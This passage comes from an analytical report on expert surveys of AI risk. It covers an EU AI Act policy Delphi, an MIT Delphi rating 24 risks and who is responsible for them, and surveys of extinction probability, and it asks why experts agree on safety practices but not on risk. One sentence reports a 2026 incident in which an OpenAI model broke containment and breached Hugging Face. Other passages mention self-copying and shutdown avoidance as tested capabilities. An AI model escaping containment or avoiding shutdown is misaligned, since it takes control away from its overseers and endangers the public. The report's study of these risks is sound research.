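| Round 2: importance of enforcement resources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4.44 |

Seven of 20 respondents did not rate the success of the risk-based approach as desirable. Few people would want a law to become outdated, so some respondents were probably rating the approach itself rather than the statement as written.

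A respondent from industry called the Act "too complex", with definitions that were too broad and ambiguous. An academic objected that a law organised around risk leaves out values that are hard to express as risks. A respondent from a think tank or nonprofit was more hopeful. This respondent thought the approach had originally handled general-purpose models poorly but that the final text dealt with them separately, and that the EU could amend parts of the law, though past updates had been slow.

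Others put less weight on the design. One academic expected the outcome to depend more on how well European institutions performed than on how the law was worded. A policymaker supported the risk-based approach but wanted the EU to concentrate on implementing it and helping companies comply. The higher importance rating for enforcement resources is consistent with these comments, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind between rounds, because the questions and many of the respondents were different.

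### What 29 experts can show

In a round of 19 people, each person accounts for about five percentage points. Eleven respondents (58%) supported the proposal that the EU should regulate AI infrastructure and chips directly, four opposed it, and four were neutral. The researchers classed this as no consensus because support fell below 60%, though one more supporter would have changed that classification.

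The panel included ten people from think tanks and nonprofits, nine academics, seven policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and three people from industry. Only one of the industry members answered the second questionnaire, so the panel's rejection of self-regulation is almost no evidence of what companies think. The researchers accepted that the mix of respondents may have favoured formal regulation. They thought this bias mattered less for the finding on enforcement because they assumed companies also want legal certainty, but they had little industry input to test that assumption.

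Five policymakers took part in the second round, and they might favour more resources for EU institutions. Even if all five rated enforcement resources "very important", at least seven other respondents did too, so the finding does not depend on policymakers alone, though it describes only this panel.

A small panel is more useful for collecting arguments, because a single comment can reveal an objection that a regulator had overlooked, even if few people share it. The panel is deliberately mixed, so how often an argument comes up is a poor guide to how common it is among experts in general.

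### What the method adds to agree/disagree statements

The weak support for notifying other labs in the 2023 GovAI survey could have reflected dislike of the idea or doubt that it would happen. Separate ratings for desirability and probability would have helped distinguish the two. If the European researchers had asked only whether robust global governance was desirable, they would have reported 86% agreement and missed the doubts about whether it would happen.

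These advantages come more from the questions than from the rounds. A one-time survey could ask for both ratings, and the OECD thresholds survey also invited respondents to give reasons. A Delphi can also let experts answer one another's arguments and then vote again. The European researchers never repeated a question, so they could not tell whether an argument, such as the one about slow updates to EU law, had persuaded anyone.

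## The MIT Delphi: 272 experts on risk levels and responsibility

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries, a much larger panel than the European one, the same questions three times. The experts largely agreed that developers of general-purpose AI, and the bodies that govern it, are most responsible for dealing with its risks. They disagreed far more about how large those risks are. Their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 was 21.5%, but individual estimates varied widely. Purely financial harm could count as a catastrophe.

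### Three rounds on 24 risks

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 1,700 risks from earlier publications into categories. They include discrimination, loss of privacy, unemployment, bioweapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency.

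Experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. They then saw histograms of the group's answers, along with other experts' comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments, and could revise their ratings in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

Each new round opened with the expert's earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Some experts changed their minds. One had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to failures involving several AI systems, and moved to "highly vulnerable" after reading the comments. Another kept their rating of vulnerability to false information, writing, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The paper doesn't compare first-round ratings with final ones, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the exchange of arguments.

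### Dividing 100 points among five levels of harm

Experts considered each risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they are doing but add no further safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. In each scenario, the experts divided their 100 points among the five levels of harm by 2030, which the researchers defined for ten areas, including these three:

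| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
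| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland. A wave of fraud that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

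The researchers also converted the points into a severity score from 1 to 5. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its share of the points gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a score of 2.55. The score treats every step up the scale as equally large, although the upper limit on financial losses rises a hundredfold with each step from negligible to severe. It is useful for ranking risks but is a poor measure of expected damage.

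### The estimates

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest severity scores:

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
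| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities, such as deception, weapons design or hacking, could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

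The five risks with the highest severity scores are almost tied, and they are not the five most likely to cause a catastrophe. False information made the list because experts put many of their points on the middle severity levels. They gave AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistook the severity ranking for a ranking by chance of catastrophe.

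The count of 18 is also uncertain. The confidence interval for false information extends below the 10% line, and Saeri and colleagues warned that slightly different definitions of the levels could move some risks across it. They chose 10% as a convenient reference point, not as a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

The percentages also can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and a race between companies could make both more likely. MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warned against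 combining the figures for this reason.

### What pragmatic mitigations changed

Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They put dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12%, and power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, but the researchers considered the rating for one of them, AI welfare, hard to interpret. This risk concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, yet the definitions of harm did not cover harm to AI systems. Experts struggled to rate it, so the researchers left it out of their main charts.

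The questionnaire didn't list the mitigations because the researchers feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers. They accepted that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. One respondent objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry does not economise on safety. Another noticed that the estimates for overreliance on AI had moved by about five percentage points, and wondered whether people were just subtracting a round number. The overall results are consistent with that suspicion, since severity scores fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for all 24 risks, a narrow range for problems as different as toxic content and bioweapons.

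The estimated chance of catastrophe generally fell most for risks that started high. Experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, or assumed that work on them was already under way, or the higher estimates may simply have had more room to fall. The study can't separate these explanations, but room to fall doesn't fully explain the pattern, because power centralisation started at 18.0% and dropped by seven points, while competitive dynamics started lower and dropped by about ten.

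The comments suggest why experts might have been more hopeful about competition than about power centralisation. One thought AI companies could reduce the competitive pressure between them fairly easily, for example by jointly owning an insurer that set minimum safety standards. Another was more pessimistic about power centralisation, because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and technical safeguards don't change that.

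### The spread behind the averages

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities describes uncertainty about the average. It comes from bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the experts' answers and measuring how much the average changes. It doesn't mean that most experts gave an answer within that range.

If 90 of the 120 experts on this risk had answered 7% and the other 30 had answered 65%, the average would be (90 × 7 + 30 × 65) / 120 = 21.5%, and the interval would run from about 17% to 26%. These results almost exactly match the paper's, even though none of the experts in this example answered within the interval.

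The real answers must also have varied widely. The published interval is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 9.5 / 3.92 = 2.4 points. With 120 experts, multiplying by the square root of 120 gives a standard deviation of about 27 points. If only 60 of them answered this question, the standard deviation would still be about 19. A panel with a standard deviation of 3 points would have produced an interval about one point wide.

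Saeri and colleagues also reported that experts "diverge sharply" on how many points to give catastrophic outcomes, even though typical severity scores clustered around "substantial". One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with an average of about 14%, arguing that such failure leads to racing and unsafe deployment. An expert on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe.

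The disagreement about misalignment was partly about what future AI will look like. One expert expected AI models to be able to complete 40 to 80 hours of a software engineer's work on their own by 2030, and thought a misaligned one could use that ability to attack critical infrastructure without anyone noticing the problem in time. Another expected many narrow systems, each optimising something like profit or user engagement, and therefore many smaller failures. A third doubted that any AI system could yet form goals of its own. All of them answered before the events of 2026, including a July incident in which, Axios reported, an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

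### What counted as a catastrophe

Axios opened its article with a "one-in-five chance" that AI would become able to produce dangerous weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions", and gave the full definition further down. The 21.5% figure combines the possibility of a million deaths with financial losses, environmental damage, loss of privacy and other harms. The experts never gave separate probabilities for each, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. The study's own website can also mislead, because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings* describes the bars in its chart as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", although each expert spread points over all five levels.

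The financial threshold may have raised some estimates considerably. The researchers increased it from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testers called the original figure too low. Some harms, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year. The question didn't specify whether the losses had to come from a single event, and $100 billion spread over five years is only $20 billion a year. Respondents who commented on fraud and cyberattacks treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level and argued that AI-related losses had already passed it. Anyone who read the question this way could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anything worse than present trends continuing.

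An expert on inequality and unemployment pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as "catastrophic" even if society as a whole became richer. The expert also asked how to rate losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which no level covered after the threshold was raised. The researchers acknowledged this gap and said that the definitions for different types of harm may not be equivalent. For example, a lasting global dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

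It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. In the thread, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them as it became widespread. Nobody in the thread replied.

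A panel member had raised much the same issue with the example of a statistical formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula overestimates function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover. The expert asked whether to count all the harm that follows from using the formula, or only the difference from what would have happened without it.

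Grilo's objection is strongest for problems that existed long before AI, such as fraud, inequality and environmental damage, and weaker for misalignment, which can't happen without AI. The definitions shown to experts mentioned AI throughout, so a careful reader would have excluded unrelated harm, but the comments show that the definitions could still be interpreted in different ways.

These problems also affect the researchers' claim that many risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". They cite guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams, and in MIT Sloan's press release the researcher Neil Thompson compares AI with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is persuasive for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but much less so for a 10% chance that fraud costs the world $100 billion over five years.

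### Who should deal with the risks

Experts also rated seven types of organisations and people on how responsible they were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible), and on how vulnerable they were to it:

| Group | Responsibility (typical medians) | Vulnerability (typical medians) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | not summarised |
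| People affected by AI without using it directly | 2–3 | 4–5 |

Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governance bodies did on most. Several experts argued that preventing harm at the source is more effective than dealing with it case by case. A single model can help with hacking, propaganda and weapons design, so a safeguard in the model can reduce several risks at once. One expert compared this to social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

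AI users, like the wider public, were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. The researchers called the mismatch a moral hazard, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to others. They noted the same mismatch in aviation and medicine, where mandatory standards and liability give companies a reason to protect the public.

Some experts rejected the majority view. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that manufacturers held responsible for every stabbing would make blunt knives. Another thought that companies that replace workers with chatbots should look after those workers, and that the chatbots' makers should not have to, since nobody expects makers of solar panels to look after coal miners. A third rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for crime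 in the way a criminal is.

The last objection exposes a weakness in the question. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked for only one rating. A regulator may have a strong obligation to act against fraud while doing nothing to cause it. One expert could rate the regulator 5 because of the obligation and another could rate it 2 because of the lack of causal influence, even if they agreed on both points. Two experts who both rated developers 5 might have had different reasons, and neither had endorsed a particular practice, such as an audit before release.

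### Agreement at the ends of the scale

The main text of the paper defines consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. The supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%, and the notes under the charts include only the 90% condition. The number of ratings that met the criterion could depend on which version the researchers used.

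Experts reached consensus on 81% of the risk and group pairs with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues concluded that experts agree most about which groups are highly vulnerable and disagree more about those in the middle of the scale.

The rule itself may explain part of this gap. "Extremely vulnerable" is the top of the scale, so if it is the median, about half of the experts or more must have chosen it. That almost guarantees meeting a 50% condition and makes a 60% one much easier to meet. A median in the middle of the scale doesn't guarantee this. If 30% of experts choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the rating fails because only 40% chose the median itself. The 90% condition is easier to meet in the middle, since it allows three answers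 around a median of 3 and only two around a median of 5. If the researchers used only that condition, as the chart notes suggest, the greater agreement at the top is more impressive.

### Little agreement on what to worry about most

At the end, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. These were the most popular:

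| Risk | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk. About twice that share chose the weapons and cyberattacks category, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not. Overlap between the categories probably makes the experts' concerns look more dispersed than they are. Someone worried about AI-designed pathogens could choose either weapons or dangerous capabilities, and between 26.8% and 48.4% of experts chose at least one of the two. Someone worried about propaganda could choose either disinformation or the loss of consensus reality (people no longer sharing a common view of the facts).

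The choices of top concerns also differed from the severity scores, with overreliance on AI ranking eighth among the concerns but 20th in severity. Experts outside the field may have found it more worrying than specialists did, or cared about harms that the definitions captured poorly, such as a gradual loss of judgement and social ties.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Saeri and colleagues distinguish between empirical disagreement, which better evidence could in principle settle, and normative disagreement, which depends on values. They consider disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because who is exposed to a risk is a factual matter, and disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, experts might agree that a cloud company supplied the computing power for a group of AI systems that caused a crash, but disagree about whether such an indirect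 contribution makes the company responsible.

The distinction is useful but oversimplified. One expert argued that users are harmed by attacks on AI systems but not exposed to them in the relevant sense, because attackers target developers and the companies that deploy the systems. That dispute is about the meaning of "vulnerable", so more data on attacks wouldn't settle it. Disagreement about responsibility is partly factual, because the definition of responsibility includes an organisation's ability to reduce a risk.

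Estimates of catastrophic risk can be tested in principle, but there is little evidence to test them against. There are records of past losses from cybercrime, but none from misalignment or extreme concentrations of power due to AI. Further rounds of the same questionnaire can't supply that evidence. The researchers suggest that experts who disagree might make more progress by designing studies together to test their competing claims.

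The study also leaves open what developers and governments should do with their responsibility. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website for the study, says that experts "point to" stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some experts argued for such measures in their comments, but the panel never rated them, nor did it rate the effectiveness, cost or side effects of any mitigation. A risk that seems catastrophic but hard to reduce might justify restricting deployment, while a moderate risk with a cheap remedy might deserve attention first. The researchers proposed a separate Delphi study to compare mitigations.

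## Why experts agree on practices but not on the probability of catastrophe

When researchers ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the median answer ranges from under 1% to 25%, depending on the group and the question. Individual answers in one forecasting tournament ranged from about one in a million to more than one in three. Yet 98% of the experts in the 2023 GovAI survey wanted labs to commission outside audits before release. Cost probably explains much of the contrast, because a cheap precaution against a terrible outcome is worthwhile over a wide range of risk estimates. People can therefore support it without agreeing on the odds. Experts may also support the same practice to prevent different harms, or agree with a vague statement without agreeing on what it involves.

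### How far apart the estimates are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the largest of these surveys, which dates from October 2023, before most of today's AI models existed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Each respondent got one of three questions at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because some people gave very high numbers.

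The second question covered the same outcome only if it resulted from human inability to control advanced AI (median 10%), and the third covered it only within the next 100 years (median 5%). Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the second question got a higher median than the first, which shows how much such numbers depend on the wording. The survey has run several times since 2016, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon".

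The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It had four stages and incentives for accuracy, according to Hadshar, who wrote about it with its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the rest were experts on AI and other large-scale risks. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100.

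The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, giving separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

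In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The question did not mention AI, so their estimates also cover nuclear war, pandemics and other causes.

| Group | Event | Median | Spread or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment due to AI, at any time | 5% | 47% gave at least 10% |
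| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 95% interval for the median: 0.10–0.75% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 3% | 95% interval for the median: 0.49–10% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% | not reported |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 10% | not reported |
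| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Middle half: 14–50%; full range: 5–95% |

Respondents disagreed more than the intervals for the XPT medians suggest, because those intervals measure only uncertainty about the median. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, individual answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

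The medians aren't directly comparable because they refer to different events. Humanity could lose control of its future without dying out, and a tenth of humanity could die without either extinction or disempowerment. The definition of catastrophe can affect the estimate more than the choice of experts. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

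Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and defined existential catastrophe for both groups as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, after eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the worried group's median probability of such a catastrophe due to AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The large initial gap is unsurprising because the organisers chose people who disagreed. But by the end both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the remaining gap.

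### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a practice sacrifices 0.1% of what is at stake to remove 10% of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2% expects the practice to save 10% × 2% = 0.2% of what is at stake, which is twice what it sacrifices. In general, a practice that sacrifices a share c of what is at stake to remove a share r of the risk is worthwhile to anyone who puts the risk above c / r, which here is 0.1% / 10% = 1%. An expert who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 50% can therefore both support the practice without first settling their disagreement.

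If the practice costs 3% instead, it is worthwhile only for people who put the risk above 30%. Even the AI safety leaders would split over it, because half of them gave answers between 14% and 50%. The AI authors would split at a much lower cost. Each of them divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most (58%) gave at least 5% to the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% gave it at least 10%. A practice that removes a tenth of the risk would therefore be worthwhile for most of them at a cost of 0.5%, but only for a minority at a cost of 1%.

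Most of the practices in the surveys probably cost far less than 0.1% of what is at stake. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates a rise in the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0% with about 12,000 expected deaths, or $100 billion, a year. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that increase would be worth $10 billion a year. Someone who thought the increase was a hundred times smaller would still value the safeguard at $100 million a year, which would pay for a lot of model testing.

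If the sacrifice a measure requires explains the pattern, experts should agree on undemanding measures whatever they think of the risk, and disagree about demanding ones roughly in line with their risk estimates. The AI authors' answers fit the first half of this prediction, since 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority. But when asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Slowing down would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of AI, whereas more safety research would require little sacrifice by comparison.

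Grace and colleagues did not report whether the people who wanted slower progress were the same ones who gave high probabilities of disaster, but they published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could check.

A smaller survey comes closer to a direct test. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, about 10% of those invited. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, but respondents did not have to estimate it. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including some about the risk and some about what to do:

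| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

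Safety researchers and people in industry differ by two points on whether the risks are overstated, but by only about 0.3 points on whether safety work is a waste of time, a statement that people in industry rejected slightly more firmly. 43% of respondents thought the risks are overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have held both views. The two are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 5% may think that people who say 50% are exaggerating and still find 5% alarming.

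Respondents disagreed much more about when to build AGI, with 23% wanting it as fast as possible, 28% soon but not as fast as possible, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. According to Field, these preferences were strongly correlated with how seriously people took the risk. This is expected if views on risk matter most when a precaution would sacrifice large benefits, as delaying AGI would if it turned out to be safe.

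The evidence from this survey is suggestive at best. The printed averages would all be possible with only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry, and a respondent can agree that researchers should be "concerned" without committing to a particular practice. The statement about safety work also combines two claims, that it slows progress and that it wastes time, and a respondent might accept only the first.

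Some sceptics have made the cost argument too. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, one wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both are "too damn high". Another said that sceptics consider 1% a high risk. The median sceptic put the risk well below 1%, though. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, a practice that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.012% of what is at stake. Many audits would probably still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin unless they also prevent less extreme harms.

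Low cost doesn't seem to explain two results from the 2023 GovAI survey. Only 42% supported telling other labs about an upcoming release, although this would cost a company little, which suggests that a practice also has to look useful. Pausing development could cost a company a fortune, but 92% agreed that labs should do it "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". That condition may make the result less of an exception. A sceptic who thinks such capabilities will probably never be detected can agree because the expected cost is almost zero, while a worried expert sees the pause as essential. They would also disagree less after such a discovery, since the sceptic would presumably revise their estimate of the risk.

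### Tests whose results could change minds

Some practices help people find out how large a risk is, even if they don't reduce it by themselves. A sceptic may want a model tested for dangerous capabilities because he or she expects the test to show that the model is safe, while a worried expert may want the same test because it could show that the model is dangerous.

Imagine a test that flags 80% of dangerous models but also 4% of safe ones, and a costly safeguard that is worthwhile only if the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 10%. By Bayes' rule, the result would change four people's estimates like this:

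| Estimate before the test | After the test flags the model | After the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 87% | 6% |
| 50% | 95% | 17% |

The person at 1% would adopt the safeguard only after a bad test result, while the person at 25% would adopt it without a test but could drop it after a good result. The test is therefore useful to both, although they disagree about what the result will be. The people at 0.1% and 50% would make the same decision whatever the result, but they might still want the test to help them persuade others.

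The adversarial collaboration supports this account to some extent. Participants looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their views most. One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps but said a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would find several years without such a result reassuring. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the two groups only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, so experts can want the same test and still expect to disagree after seeing the result.

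An experiment later narrowed a disagreement about biological risk. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory work relevant to making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with access to AI models from mid-2025 completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with internet access alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports surveys of 77 superforecasters and experts before they knew the results and of 65 of them afterwards.

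Before participants saw the trial results, their median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2% and the range became notably narrower. Participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial results may not explain the whole change. Still, eight weeks of argument in 2023 had hardly changed the views of sceptics and worriers, which suggests that new data can change people's views more than discussion can.

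The value of information can't explain the whole pattern of support in the 2023 GovAI survey. Safety restrictions on models had 98% support, the same as capability evaluations, although restrictions produce little information. Only 59% supported scrutiny by other labs, even though it would produce a lot of information.

### The same practice for different harms

An expert who thinks human extinction is very unlikely may still support audits out of concern about discrimination, fraud or propaganda. If many experts reason this way, support for a practice should depend little on how likely they think extinction is, and practices that address several kinds of harm should be more popular than those that address only one.

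The AI authors also worried about other risks. Of those surveyed, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Another risk, dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, also concerned 73% to that degree. Only 47% gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%.

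The gap between the sceptics and the worried group also shrinks when the question covers a broader set of harms and a longer period. In the adversarial collaboration, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next 1,000 years. The median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, compared with 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100. Sceptics who expect such outcomes much later than the others still have some reason to want institutions that can handle them.

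The 2024 mitigations survey provides the best evidence, because the experts rated every measure against four risks. A majority thought third-party audits would reduce each of the four, but capability restrictions had majority support for only two. A general question about whether companies should use a measure would combine support based on any of these risks into a single percentage.

Experts who agree on a practice in general may still disagree about its details. An auditor checking for discrimination needs data on how a model treats different groups of people, while an auditor testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons needs biologists and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. With limited time and money, experts who had all agreed to "an audit" could compete over what it should cover. Answers to ranking questions show signs of this. In the European policy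 Delphi, respondents barely agreed on the order of five priorities.

### Whether vague statements hide the disagreement

A last possible explanation is that vague wording makes experts seem to agree more than they do. If a statement calls for "appropriate" restrictions on "powerful" models, each reader can imagine a version that suits their own view of the risk. In that case, agreement should fall as the wording becomes more precise, even if the cost to companies stays the same. In the OECD thresholds survey, support did weaken as statements came closer to binding rules about when a model may be released. But those rules would also cost companies more than general principles would, so cost could also explain the drop.

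Separating the cost explanation from the vagueness explanation would require cheap practices with precise descriptions and expensive ones with vague descriptions. The 2023 survey has a few that come close. Bug bounty programmes are cheap and fairly concrete, and 94% supported them, which favours the cost explanation. Security "eventually" equal to that of intelligence agencies would be very expensive, but 88% agreed with it, which better fits the vagueness explanation. A few examples from one survey can't establish how much each factor contributes, especially since nobody asked the respondents what they thought the practices would cost.

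None of the surveys of practices also collected each respondent's probability of catastrophe. Doing so would allow a much better test of why experts agree on practices. If they agree because the practices are cheap, risk estimates should predict support for expensive measures but not for cheap ones. If they agree because the practices are vaguely worded, a precise version of a cheap measure should also divide them.

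### Estimates of risk with and without safeguards

A few researchers have asked experts how much a safeguard would change a specific risk, which connects the two kinds of question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for a series of hypothetical situations. These were the experts' medians:

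| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
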